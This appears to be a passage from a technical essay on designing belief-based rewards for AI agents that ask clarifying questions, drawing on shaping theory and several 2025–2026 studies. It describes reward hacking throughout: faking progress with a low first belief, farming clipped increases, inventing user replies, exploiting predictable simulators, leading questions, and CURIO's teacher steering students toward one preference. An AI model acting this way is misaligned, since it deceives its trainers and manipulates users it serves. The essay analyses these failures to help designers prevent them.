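In the combined reward, the belief term α log₂ b(i) arrives once, just before the agent acts, so it doesn't separate the good questions from the useless ones. A designer can split it up by scoring the belief after every turn and paying for the change:

pay for turn t = S(bₜ, i) − S(bₜ₋₁, i)

Here b₀ is the belief before the first question, and S is a proper score such as the log score. Adding up the pay for all T turns cancels every score except the last and the first:

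total pay = S(b_T, i) − S(b₀, i)

Mathematicians say that such a sum telescopes. In the example of two Sams and two reports, the split looks like this when the agent asks both useful questions:

| Conversation so far | Probability of the true intent | Log score (bits) | Pay for the turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request only | 0.25 | −2 | |
| "Which report?" answered | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| "Which Sam?" answered | 1 | 0 | 1 |

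A third question that taught the agent nothing would earn 0.

Splitting the reward across turns only helps if training gives each turn its own advantage. If GRPO adds up a conversation's rewards and applies one advantage to every token, the intermediate scores cancel and the policy learns exactly what it would have learned from the final score. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses this cancellation to avoid computing intermediate scores.

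A turn's advantage can be based on that turn's reward alone or on that reward plus all later rewards in the conversation. Using the turn's reward alone is less noisy but ignores how the turn helps later ones. Suppose the agent asks, "Is it the same Sam as last time?" without knowing who received the last report. The answer is worth 0 bits until the agent also asks who that was, and then the second question is credited with the whole bit.

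### Potential-based shaping

The idea of paying for differences comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They studied how to add guiding rewards to a task without changing which policy is best. Their answer uses a potential Φ, a fixed function that gives every state of the task a number. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

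where γ is the discount, the factor by which a reward loses value for each step it is delayed. Over H steps, the discounted extras telescope to γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀). If the potential of the final state is 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so every policy's expected total shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also prove that no other form of extra reward has this guarantee in every environment.

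*HarnessMDP* (2026) gives the same proof for language-model agents with a fixed number of steps. According to *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), the potential may depend on the whole conversation history, as a belief does, as long as the discounts match and the final potential is zero.

The zero at the end is easy to forget, but leaving it out changes what the reward does. Suppose the agent knows which report to send but not which Sam should get it, so its log score is −1. The task and each bit of belief are each worth 1, and asking carries a penalty of 0.6 because this user hates questions.

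| Reward | Guess now | Ask, then send |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task reward minus the cost of asking | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| The same, plus the change in belief score | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| The same, plus full shaping with a final potential of 0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

With full shaping, the last step moves the potential from the agent's current score to 0. An agent that guesses therefore still receives the missing bit as reward, so guessing remains the better choice, as it is under the task reward. Without that last step, shaping rewards the agent for what it knows at the end, and asking becomes the better choice.

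Both designs are legitimate. Full shaping only helps the policy find good behavior faster. Rewarding the last score minus the first favors the policy that is best for the combined reward, which deliberately values information, so that policy may ask more questions than the task alone would justify. A designer who wants a guarantee that the best policy for the task reward stays the same has to include the final step.

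In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs* (2013), Eck, Soh and colleagues extended shaping to agents that can't observe the true state and hold a belief about it instead. One of their potentials measures how certain the belief is, whether or not it is correct. They tested the method on RockSample, where an agent on a grid can check rocks of unknown quality, collect the good ones and leave for a guaranteed 10 points. An agent that planned only a few steps ahead tended to leave too early. The most successful potential favored beliefs that were certain about all the rocks before the agent left.

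Certainty was a safe potential there because the program computed the belief from a known model of the sensors, and the agent could change that belief only by moving and checking rocks. A language model that writes its own belief can change the potential by writing different numbers, so Φ is no longer a fixed function of the state. The starting term then depends on the policy, and the proof no longer holds. Under full shaping, the total extra reward is −S(b₀, i), so the agent would maximize it by starting with the lowest-scoring belief it can write.

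The standard proof also doesn't cover a potential that changes during training. *Length Value Model* (2026), whose potential is a model's estimate of how much text remains, therefore recommends a pretrained, fixed estimator.

### A low first belief creates false progress

Suppose the request contains evidence of what the user wants, perhaps because this user usually sends the March report to Sam Ortiz. The warranted belief before any question is 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1. The agent writes 0.25 for each intent, asks a useless question, and then writes the warranted numbers.

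| First stated belief | Expected first score | Expected score of the honest belief | False progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | −1.36 | −1.36 | 0 |
| 0.25 each | −2 | −1.36 | 0.64 bits |
| 0.01, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | −5.13 | −1.36 | 3.77 bits |

This trick is hard to notice because the uniform belief looks modest. The starting belief in the last row looks worse but earns more reward, and under the log score an agent could increase that reward without limit. Under the Brier score, starting from a uniform belief earns 0.27 of false progress, and the maximum is 1.32, which an agent gets by starting out certain of one of the unlikely intents.

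A strictly proper score doesn't prevent this. It rewards honesty in the last statement, but because the total subtracts the first belief's score, it also rewards the agent for misstating that first belief.

The first belief therefore has to come from outside the agent. A frozen estimator can compute it from the request before the agent writes anything, or the designer can fix it at 0.25 for each intent. A fixed value needn't be accurate, because it adds the same constant to the reward of every conversation about that request, and GRPO removes the constant when it subtracts the group's mean reward.

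With a frozen estimator, each turn after the first starts from the previous turn's final score, so an agent gains nothing overall by confusing the estimator in one turn to show more progress in the next. CIGAsk lacks this protection because it compares the score with and without the user's reply. Each turn's starting point therefore includes the agent's latest question, and the intermediate scores don't cancel when the rewards are added up.

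### Honest statements in the middle earn nothing

Cancellation also removes the reward for honesty in the statements between the first and last. In the two-question conversation above, where the designer fixes the first belief, the agent should give the true intent a probability of 0.5 after the first answer. Suppose it writes 0.01 instead.

| Statement after the first answer | Pay for turn 1 | Pay for turn 2 | Total |
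| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 (honest) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.01 | −4.64 | 6.64 | 2 |

The agent neither gains nor loses by lying in its middle statements, so they could drift into nonsense if it is trained on the total. That matters if the designer wants to use them, for example to decide when the agent knows enough to act.

Crediting each turn with only its own reward solves the problem. When the agent states its belief in turn 1, the starting score is already fixed, so honesty maximizes that turn's expected reward. By turn 2, the agent can't change what it stated in turn 1. Ignoring later rewards keeps the statements honest, though it also undervalues some questions.

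Discounting restores a little of the incentive when training credits each turn with all later rewards as well as its own. If the designer sets each reward to the plain difference between consecutive scores but training discounts later rewards by γ, each middle score keeps a weight proportional to 1 − γ. With γ = 0.95, that is about a twentieth of its full weight.

If the reward includes a separate average of the scores at every turn, the agent could raise that average by prolonging the conversation after it knows the answer. Scoring at fixed turns, and carrying the last belief forward if the conversation ends early, avoids this.

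### Paying only for increases

Many designers dislike giving negative rewards for a question that happened to mislead the agent, so they reward increases and ignore decreases. The rewards then no longer add up to the agent's net progress. If the probability of the true intent goes from 0.25 to 0.5, back to 0.25, and then to 0.5 again, the log score changes by +1, −1 and +1 bits. The net progress is 1 bit, but an agent rewarded only for increases receives 2. It receives another bit each time the probability falls and recovers in this way.

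Reinforcement learning has an old example of the same mistake. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's 1998 account of teaching a simulated agent to ride a bicycle. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

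A clarifying agent can profit from clipping without manipulating anybody. Suppose two intents are equally likely. A clear question settles the matter and earns 1 bit. A vague question gets a reply that points to the true intent only 75% of the time, and the errors are independent from one reply to the next. An honest belief then moves back and forth as the replies come in:

| Questions asked | Expected true progress | Expected pay for increases only |
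| --- | --- | --- |
| One clear question | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| One vague question | 0.19 bits | 0.44 bits |
| Three vague questions | 0.45 bits | 1.04 bits |

Three vague questions earn slightly more than the clear one, although they leave the agent with less than half the information.

Equal limits on gains and losses removed the bias from a single question in CIGAsk's case, but they don't make the turn rewards add up to the overall change in score. With a limit of 1 bit per turn, the agent loses 1 bit of reward for a sudden fall of 3 bits and gains 3 for a recovery in three steps. Limiting the score before taking differences is safer, for instance by not letting the estimator's probability fall below a small floor. The differences then still add up to the last limited score minus the first, so nothing that happens between the first and last turns can add to the total.

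### ΔBelief-RL clips, and works

Clipping can still perform well in practice. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, trained agents to play twenty questions, in which the agent has up to 20 yes/no questions to identify a secret word. Their method, ΔBelief-RL, measures belief as the probability that the policy itself gives to the secret word after each answer, so the scorer is anchored but moving. The reward for turn t is

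rₜ = outcome + λ max(log bₜ − log bₜ₋₁, 0) + penalties

If the agent finds the word, every turn in that game receives an outcome reward of 2. The penalties are 0.05 per turn, 1 for repeating a question and 5 for an invalid one. Each turn has its own advantage, calculated by comparing its reward with the rewards for the same turn in the other games of the group.

Auzina and colleagues first checked the belief signal on games that another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, had played. The probability that untrained Qwen3 models assigned to the secret word rose as the answers came in, and it rose faster in successful games. This is good evidence that the measure tracks real progress, because the policy hadn't written the questions.

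They then trained two Qwen3 models, using a larger one as the simulated user. Both models first learned from examples of successful games. The table gives success on words that weren't used in training.

| Model | After learning from examples | Plain GRPO | ΔBelief-RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10.0% | 16.5% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3% | 24.4% | 33.7% |

In another comparison in the same work, the 4B model reached 35.7%, compared with 14.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2, which has about 670 billion parameters. The trained 4B model also beat plain GRPO by 11 percentage points on simulated customer-service problems and by 28.5 points on murder mysteries. Its success stayed between 31% and 38% when other models played the user. Plain GRPO gives one advantage to the whole game, so part of the gain may come from scoring turns separately rather than from the belief reward.

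Without clipping, large and often negative values swamped the outcome reward and training went worse. The raw changes in log-probability ranged from about −22 to 24, so with λ = 0.1 the largest rise added 2.4 to the reward, more than winning the game did. A version that used a lagged copy of the policy as a reference also did worse, but it had the same large negative values, so this doesn't show that updating the scorer more slowly was harmful. At λ = 0.5 and above, training collapsed even with clipping.

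Auzina and colleagues report no sign that the agents learned to make their belief oscillate. The number of questions per game and the share of repeated questions both fell faster than under plain GRPO, the opposite of what one would expect from an agent that prolongs games to collect more increases. Average belief also rose steadily, but averaging over many games can hide swings within each one. They don't compare the sum of all increases with the net change in each game, which would show whether belief oscillated.

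Their set-up also discourages oscillation. Over a whole game, a fall and recovery in the probability incur 0.1 in turn penalties, so the recovery has to multiply the probability by at least e (about 2.7) to offset them. A swing between 0.25 and 0.5 would earn only 0.07. The turn that lowers the belief also gets no credit for the later recovery. A designer who copied the clip but dropped the turn penalty, or credited each turn with all later rewards, would lose these protections.

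The trained agents still wasted questions. In one game with the secret word "honeycrisp", the 4B model learned that the fruit was an apple, a pear or an orange. Five of its next six questions were about other fruit, including bananas, grapes and pineapples.

### CURIO compares the forms directly

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, tested several belief rewards side by side. Their method, CURIO, trains a teacher to adapt to a simulated student who prefers either stories or hands-on activities. A frozen Gemma 7B model, prompted as a classifier, reads the conversation after each turn and gives a probability for each preference. If p is the classifier's distribution, u* the student's true preference and |U| the number of possible preferences, the rewards are:

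| Name | Reward after a turn | Anchored to the truth? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DiffAcc | pₜ₊₁(u*) − pₜ(u*) | Yes |
| DiffLogAcc | log pₜ₊₁(u*) − log pₜ(u*) | Yes |
| Acc | pₜ₊₁(u*) − 1/\|U\| | Yes |
| Entropy | log \|U\| − H(pₜ₊₁) | No |
| InfoGain | KL(pₜ₊₁ ‖ pₜ) | No |

DiffAcc and DiffLogAcc reward changes in the belief, while Acc and Entropy reward its level at every turn. Wan and colleagues also define a differential version of the entropy reward but don't include it in their comparisons.

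They multiplied each reward by 9 and added it to a general reward for good teaching, which did not depend on the student's preference. The baseline used the teaching reward alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro compared pairs of conversations, judging which teacher adapted better to the student and, separately, which conversation was better overall. The figures are the shares of comparisons that each version won against the baseline.

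| Extra reward | Adapts to story-lovers | Adapts to hands-on learners | Overall quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiffAcc | 94% | 56.5% | 40.3% |
| DiffLogAcc | 94.5% | 53.5% | 57.5% |
| Acc | 66.5% | 59.5% | 40.5% |
| InfoGain | 66.5% | 81.5% | 33% |
| Entropy | 0.5% | 96% | 64.8% |

All three anchored rewards improved adaptation for both kinds of student, but the entropy reward produced a teacher that treated nearly everyone as a hands-on learner. In one example, the student said they loved stories and games. The teacher replied that it preferred hands-on learning "too" and proposed experiments, and the student soon agreed that they learned best by doing things. The classifier could then be confident about the student, which was all the reward required. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior".

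The teacher that ignored half the students also won the most comparisons on overall quality, so a designer who checked only whether the conversations were pleasant and clear would have chosen it.

The entropy reward probably wasn't the only cause. The baseline also leaned towards hands-on teaching, and Wan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to a teaching reward that didn't account for preferences. InfoGain had no anchor either, yet it beat the baseline for both kinds of student. The experiment therefore shows that an unanchored reward can steer users towards one type, but not that it always will.

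Rewarding the level of the belief created a different problem by giving teachers a reason to prolong their conversations. While the classifier's probability for the true preference stays at 0.95, Acc gives a reward of 0.45 for every further turn, or 4.05 after multiplication by 9, and DiffAcc gives nothing more. Teachers trained with Acc did learn to prolong their conversations, but those trained with DiffLogAcc did not. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes the same problem in other tasks, where repeated bonuses at each step can favor longer episodes or delay their end.

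The effect on quality is less clear. DiffLogAcc, which takes both differences and logarithms, beat Acc in 81% of quality comparisons, but DiffAcc, which takes only differences, beat it in 54.5%. The logarithm may therefore account for much of the improvement.

Wan and colleagues justify the differential rewards with the theorem of Eck and colleagues, under which the best policy shouldn't change. But the rewards Wan and colleagues define leave out the discount and the final step to zero, so the teacher is rewarded for the classifier's final belief. This was probably useful, because the teaching reward didn't depend on preferences, and an added reward that left the best policy unchanged would have given the teacher little lasting reason to adapt.

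All these comparisons involve a choice between two preferences, which a single question can settle. Wan and colleagues also built a harder task with eight kinds of exercise advice, but they report results on it only for a scripted agent.

### Paying for movement can favor learning less

InfoGain rewards how far the belief moved, not how much a score of the belief rose. Many measures of movement give the wrong incentive when added up over turns. In the earlier example from Viteri and colleagues, the sum of absolute changes in probability was higher for learning three of four unknown bits one at a time than for learning all four at once. The Hellinger measure, which adds up the squared changes in the square roots of the probabilities, also gives a higher total for the three bits (1.76) than for all four (1.5).

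A fair yes/no answer always moves the belief by 1 on the absolute measure, whether it cuts sixteen possibilities to eight or two to one. No single step can move the belief by more than 2, however much the agent learns, so an agent can always earn more by taking enough small steps. The Hellinger measure has the same flaw, since each fair answer moves the belief by 0.59 and no step can move it by more than 2.

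Discounting doesn't remove the problem unless it is fairly heavy. Viteri and colleagues show that both measures still score the three bits higher for every discount factor from 0.9 upwards.

Information and Brier gains avoid this because the expected value of each gain is the rise in a fixed function of the belief, so the intermediate values cancel on average when the gains are summed. Viteri and colleagues prove a general version for a finite list of intents that all have nonzero prior probability. If the reward is the total expected rise in any continuous, strictly convex function of the belief, the kind that generates a strictly proper score, then a way of acting that yields strictly better evidence than another earns strictly more.

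The proof assumes that the belief follows Bayes' rule, but a language model used as a classifier may not. Suppose an agent moves the classifier's probabilities for two intents from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1, and then back. The KL measure rewards the first move with 0.53 bits and the return with 0.74, a total of 1.27 bits for no net change in belief. The change in log score for the true intent adds up to exactly 0 over the round trip, whatever the classifier does in between.

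## Protect the true intent and the user's answers from the agent

A strictly proper score rewards honesty about a recorded intent, given a conversation. The proof treats the record and the conversation as fixed, but the agent writes half of the conversation, and in some designs its words also influence the record.

### A simulator that answers any question

In the example with two Sams and two reports, suppose the agent asks, "Anything else I should know?" and the simulated user replies, "The March report, to Sam Ortiz." The warranted belief in the true intent rises from 0.25 to 1, so the agent earns 2 bits, twice what it could earn with the best yes/no question. The agent reports its final belief honestly and the belief is correct, so no scoring rule would detect that the simulated user gave away the intent.

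Deng and colleagues ran into this in preliminary training. They initially used a standard user prompt that tells the simulator to reveal its instructions gradually. The simulator revealed the next part of the goal whenever the agent asked a general question, and the policy soon learned to ask almost only general questions. This earned high rewards but failed on harder tasks where the agent had to ask for a precise detail.

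They therefore trained against a strict simulator, which gives out task details only when a question is specific and relevant. Its prompt includes these rules:

- Answer a vague question such as "Can you tell me more?" with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked."
- If a question is too vague to answer, ask the agent to be more specific.
- If the instructions don't contain a detail, say that you don't remember it.
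- If the agent sends placeholder text, reply "Who are you talking to?"

The last rule is presumably there because the policy sometimes copied the words "your clarifying question here" from its own instructions.

The simulator that Li and colleagues used for questions about financial tables has similar rules. It receives the user's intended meaning but not the correct answer. It must address only the one thing the agent asked about, in under 20 words, and must never mention a figure. Their reward is the likelihood of the correct figure, so a simulator that named it would reveal the answer as well as the intent. *RLVER* (2025), which trains empathetic agents, also uses a simulator that must not reveal its hidden objectives, and gives it a character profile and background so that it still has plenty to say.

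A policy trained with a strict simulated user learns that asking "Is there anything else?" is worthless, even though real people often answer it usefully. Deng and colleagues tested their clarifier with the standard simulator, so their results show that it works with a more helpful simulated user, but not whether it works with people.

An agent can also exploit a strict simulator if its replies are predictable. *LOGIGEN* (2026), which generates training tasks for agents, describes "user-simulator hacking", where the agent learns phrasings that get extra hints or favorable replies from a particular simulator. When the simulator's temperature was 0.1, its replies hardly varied, and training rewards stayed high while the agent's real competence declined. At a temperature of 1.0, the agent's competence did not decline.

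The simulator must also be able to follow its rules. Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the simulator with two smaller models and checked eight conversations by hand for each. Qwen2.5-7B's replies matched the intent in all eight, but Qwen2.5-3B's matched in only one. When the agent asked which expense the user meant, the 3B model replied "research and development", although the intent was selling and administrative costs. Such a reply makes a good question look harmful because it lowers the probability of the correct answer. Policies trained with the 7B simulator reached an F1 of 0.783, close to the 0.795 with GPT-4o. With the 3B simulator, F1 fell to 0.677, and the share of ambiguous requests that the policy clarified fell from 87% to 46%.

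### Questions that the agent answers itself

A policy that generates text can also write the user's answers. Li and colleagues found two common failures among their policy's clarifying turns. In self-completion, the policy asks a question and supplies a plausible answer in the same turn, as in "Which year do you mean? 2019." In declarative reformulation, it restates the request without asking anything. In both cases, the simulator has no real question to answer, and its reply adds little. Removing the bonus for asking at the right time roughly doubled the rate of failed clarifications. The policy also asked less often and asked worse questions.

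An invented reply earns nothing directly under CIGAsk, because both sides of its comparison include the agent's own turn, but a before-and-after reward does count it. Suppose the user is equally likely to want March or June, the agent invents the answer "March", and the scorer's probability for March rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The agent gains 0.85 bits if the user wanted March and loses 2.32 if the user wanted June, an average loss of 0.74. A log score of the true intent therefore discourages invention. But if the designer rewards only increases, the average becomes a gain of 0.42 bits.

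The direct remedy is for the program that runs the conversation to cut off the agent's turn at the end of its question, label each speaker itself, and accept as a reply only text that came from the simulator. Li and colleagues also deduct 0.3 for a malformed clarification. Format checks won't catch every restated request, because the agent can put a restatement inside a correctly marked question. But a restatement earns almost no reward, so a small penalty for each question should leave the agent worse off for asking it.

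### Leading questions and users who go along with them

When an agent asks a leading question, users sometimes agree to things they don't want because they are polite or in a hurry. The software has nothing to block, because the reply really does come from the user.

Suppose half of all users want the March report and half want June. The agent asks, "You want the March report, right?" Everyone who wants March says yes, and so do 40% of those who want June. If the designer records each user's answer as their true intent, the record lists March for 70% of users. The agent can then state complete certainty after every reply and match the record every time, yet 20% of all users get the wrong report.

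| Question | Information reward, scored against the recorded answer | Information reward, scored against the original intent | Users who get the wrong report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Which report, March or June?" | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0% |
| "You want the March report, right?" | 1 bit | 0.40 bits | 20% |

Scoring against the original intent gives the leading question so little reward because an honest agent can assign March a probability of only 0.71 after a yes. Scoring against the recorded answer gives the leading and open questions the same reward. If open questions sometimes get unclear replies, this second method wrongly favors the leading question, because a yes is always clear.

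Scoring against the original intent fixes the example only because its simulated users give in to leading questions as often as real users do. A simulator that always sticks to its instructions would answer "No, June", and the leading question would get the full bit of reward in training. The agent would learn that leading questions are harmless and then use them on people who give in. So the simulator has to be strict about vague questions but give in to leading ones at a realistic rate, which the designer would need to measure with people.

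### When the agent can change what the user wants

In the leading-question example, the user still wants June after saying yes. An agent may instead persuade the user to want March, and then even a truthful user will confirm the agent's forecast. Forecasts that influence the outcome they predict are called performative. A forecast of a bank run, for instance, can lead people to withdraw their money.

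The theory of proper scores normally rules this out by assumption. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes McCarthy's 1956 paper, which assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event. Deng and colleagues make the same assumption when they derive their reward, since they treat the user's goal as fixed before the agent asks anything.

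An agent that can change the user doesn't need evidence to raise its expected log score. If half of users want March, and the agent's remark that "most people take March" raises that share to 80%, entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.72. The agent gains 0.28 bits of reward without learning anything about what users originally wanted. CURIO's entropy-trained teacher talked its students into hands-on learning in much the same way.

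An agent that can influence the outcome it predicts may also score best with a dishonest report. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) describe this influence with a function f, where f(b) gives the outcome's probabilities after the agent reports b. A report is honest if it is a fixed point, b = f(b), so that it is still accurate after the agent announces it. They prove that for every strictly proper score there are cases where the only honest report doesn't have the highest expected score. Under fairly mild conditions on how f varies, the best-scoring report is almost never honest, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

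Suppose 70% of users want March, and the agent tells each user its probability that they do. Users drift toward what they hear, so f(b) = 0.7 + α(b − 0.7), where α is the strength of this influence. The honest report is always 0.7, with an expected Brier loss of 0.42.

| Influence α | Report with the lowest loss | Users who then want March | Expected Brier loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.70 | 70% | 0.42 |
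| 0.25 | 0.80 | 72.5% | 0.41 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 82% | 0.36 |

At an influence of 0.4, the agent scores best by claiming certainty although 18% of users still want June, so belief collapse returns even under a strictly proper score.

The effect isn't limited to chosen numbers like these. Oesterheld and colleagues generated about 950 random linear influences on a forecast with five outcomes. Under the Brier score, the best-scoring report was on average 0.10 away from the resulting probabilities.

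#### Repairing the score or the training

A different scoring rule helps only in the simplest case. With two outcomes and a known limit on the influence, Oesterheld and colleagues can construct a score that keeps the best report as close to honest as the designer likes. However, that score must penalize an error near one probability exponentially more than the same error near another, which would make training lopsided. They prove that no proper score can keep reports this close to honest with three or more outcomes, and a clarifying agent usually faces more than two possible intents. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found a class of scores that deters manipulation, but that result is also for two outcomes and relies on a model that includes audits.

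Changing the training method is more promising. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, an agent reaches honest fixed points if training improves the report while holding the outcome probabilities constant and lets the outcomes respond only afterward. Ordinary supervised learning on finished conversations works this way, since each update moves the stated probability toward what happened and gives no credit for causing it. Reinforcement learning does give that credit, because the reward arrives after the user has reacted. A designer could therefore train the agent's stated beliefs by supervised learning and its questions by reinforcement learning, though the questions could still steer the user.

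Two later proposals cancel the reward for a predictable user. Boeken and colleagues subtract an estimate of the outcome's own uncertainty from the loss, which leaves only the gap between the forecast and the outcome probabilities. For a yes/no outcome observed n times under the same forecast b, with a share p̂ of yeses, the Brier version is

(p̂ − b)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

This needs at least two outcomes per forecast. A designer can rerun a simulated user, but a real one answers once.

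*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) has several forecasters predict the same outcome and rewards each with its own score minus the average score of the others. If one forecaster makes the outcome easier to predict, the others gain equally, so none of them benefits from steering it. Hudson proves this for forecasts of what would follow from each possible action, and in a toy environment the method also removed manipulation that models had already learned. GRPO also subtracts a group average, but this doesn't remove the incentive to steer, because each output in a group leads to its own conversation. An output that steers the user still scores higher than the others in its group.

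Both proposals discourage steering by cancelling the reward for lower entropy, but that reward is also what encourages a clarifying agent to ask good questions. Without it, an agent that asks nothing and honestly reports 0.5 does as well as one that found out the answer. The methods therefore suit a model whose only task is to forecast. For a clarifying agent, the reward for asking has to come from a separate score, based on an intent that the agent can't change.

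#### Incentives that training hides

An incentive can exist without the agent acting on it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) describe a recommender system scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its audience to be easier to predict. They call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it weren't there, and they look for changes to training that would lead the learner to act on it.

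In one test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next one by 1. Learners that trained only on the immediate reward almost always defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then ran many learners in parallel and repeatedly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. The reward stayed the same, but agents in large populations often learned to cooperate. A different algorithm, Q-learning, learned to cooperate without this selection in three of five runs.

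If a clarifying agent's turns are each credited only with their own reward, the agent has no direct reason to influence the user in turn 1 to make them easier to predict in turn 3. But a designer who trains ten versions and keeps the one with the best total score selects for that behavior. Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in simple tests but failed in a simulated news recommender.

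### Choosing the source of truth

None of the possible records of intent stops a simulator from revealing too much, because that problem lies in the evidence. The records differ in how well they resist the agent's other ways of gaming the reward.

| Source of the recorded intent | Invented reply | Leading question | Changing what the user wants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drawn before the conversation | Loses on average | Loses, if simulated users are realistically compliant | Earns nothing |
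| Third party who sees only the request | Loses on average | Loses, if users are realistically compliant | Earns nothing |
| Third party who reads the whole conversation | Can succeed | Can succeed | Can succeed |
| The user's later confirmation | Loses on average | Can succeed | Can succeed |

Drawing the intent first gives the strongest protection, and in simulation it costs nothing. It isn't available for real users, whose intent nobody assigned.

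A third party can label real requests, but an outsider by definition can't settle what an ambiguous one means. If the labeler always assumes that "the report" means the latest one, the agent learns to predict that assumption. Extra context, such as what the user did the following week, would help. Li and colleagues instead use human labels to mark which requests are ambiguous enough to deserve a question. They warn that the bonus reflects the annotators' judgment, so the agent may work less well for people who phrase requests differently.

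Only the user can say that the recorded intent was wrong, and users often disagree with the record. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-Bench tasks and then judge the result. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the benchmark's automatic check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The check requires the database to end in one exact state, so it can reject other valid solutions. But the participants were acting out written instructions and may have missed errors in the order records, so neither verdict is clearly right.

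A designer who relies on the user's confirmation can make it harder for the agent to influence by having someone else ask for it, some time after the conversation, with a neutral question that shows all the options. This removes most false yeses, but it doesn't help if the user has sincerely changed their mind. Hudson notes the same weakness in paying an adviser according to how well things turn out for the person advised, which can fail when the outcome changes what the person values or how honestly they can report it.

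### Intents that are vague or still forming

Some users have no exact intent and may be happy with either report. If the designer's record must name one report, an honest agent can never score above −1 bit, and it has a reason to press the user to choose. Adding "either will do" to the list of intents solves this, because the agent can then get full credit for learning that the user doesn't mind.

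Other intents form as the user learns more. Someone who asks for "a flight next week" may choose Tuesday only after seeing the prices. A good assistant influences users in this way, and Krueger and colleagues point out that nobody should want to prevent changes of preference that come from good arguments or evidence. In simulation, the designer can fix the rule the user chooses by, such as "the cheapest flight that arrives before noon", instead of the final choice. The true intent is then whichever existing flight the rule picks. The agent can inform this user but can't change the rule.

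Real users don't have a written rule, but the agent can forecast their choice under stated conditions, such as a 0.7 probability that they will take Tuesday if they see both prices. Boeken and colleagues prove that such a conditional forecast has a single correct value if the forecast affects the outcome only through the condition. Here, the user would have to respond to the prices and not to the agent's opinion.

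Even so, a proper score can reward the wrong behavior, because the agent may influence which condition occurs. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010). One action succeeds 50% of the time and another 25%, and a decision maker takes whichever the forecaster rates higher. If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker takes the better action, and the forecaster's expected score is −0.25 on a Brier scale. If the forecaster claims that the better action succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision maker takes the worse one, so nobody tests the false claim. The forecaster's expected score rises to −0.19 because the worse action's outcome is easier to predict.

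A booking agent could do the same by hiding options. If users who see two flights split evenly between them, the uncertainty about a user's choice is 1 bit. If the agent shows only one flight and 95% of users accept it, the uncertainty is 0.29 bits. So the designer has to either decide which options the user sees, or leave such choices out of the belief score and judge the agent on whether users are satisfied later.

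### How far simulated users differ from people

Drawing the user's intent before the conversation protects the truth label from the agent, but it means training with simulated users. Zhou and colleagues compared human participants with 31 simulators, using the same agent and tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. The best simulator scored 76.0 on a scale of similarity to human users, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

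Simulated users reply differently from people, and a clarifying agent learns from those replies. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, while 15% of people's messages were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. Simulators also tended to supply names, order numbers and dates up front. An agent trained on such full replies will probably overestimate how much each question will reveal, and its beliefs may be overconfident when a person replies in only a few words.

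People also complained more when the agent got something wrong, while GPT-4o more often tried another approach (in 19.1% of its messages, against 8.4% of people's). This suggests that some simulators go along with an agent more readily than people do, although the figures cover whole conversations, not just replies to a mistaken suggestion.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulated users can make an agent look either more or less successful than it is with real people. They chose 18 τ-Bench retail tasks at six levels of difficulty, based on how often GPT-4o succeeded with a simulated user. GPT-4o succeeded with 39% of American participants on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, and with 31% on tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation. Some of the second gap may be luck, since each task's level was based on five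 runs. On the full set of retail tasks, success also ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which model simulated the user.

The simulators also represented some groups of people less accurately than others. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and human success rates was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. An agent trained to read simulated replies could therefore misjudge some groups' intents more often without this showing in its training score.

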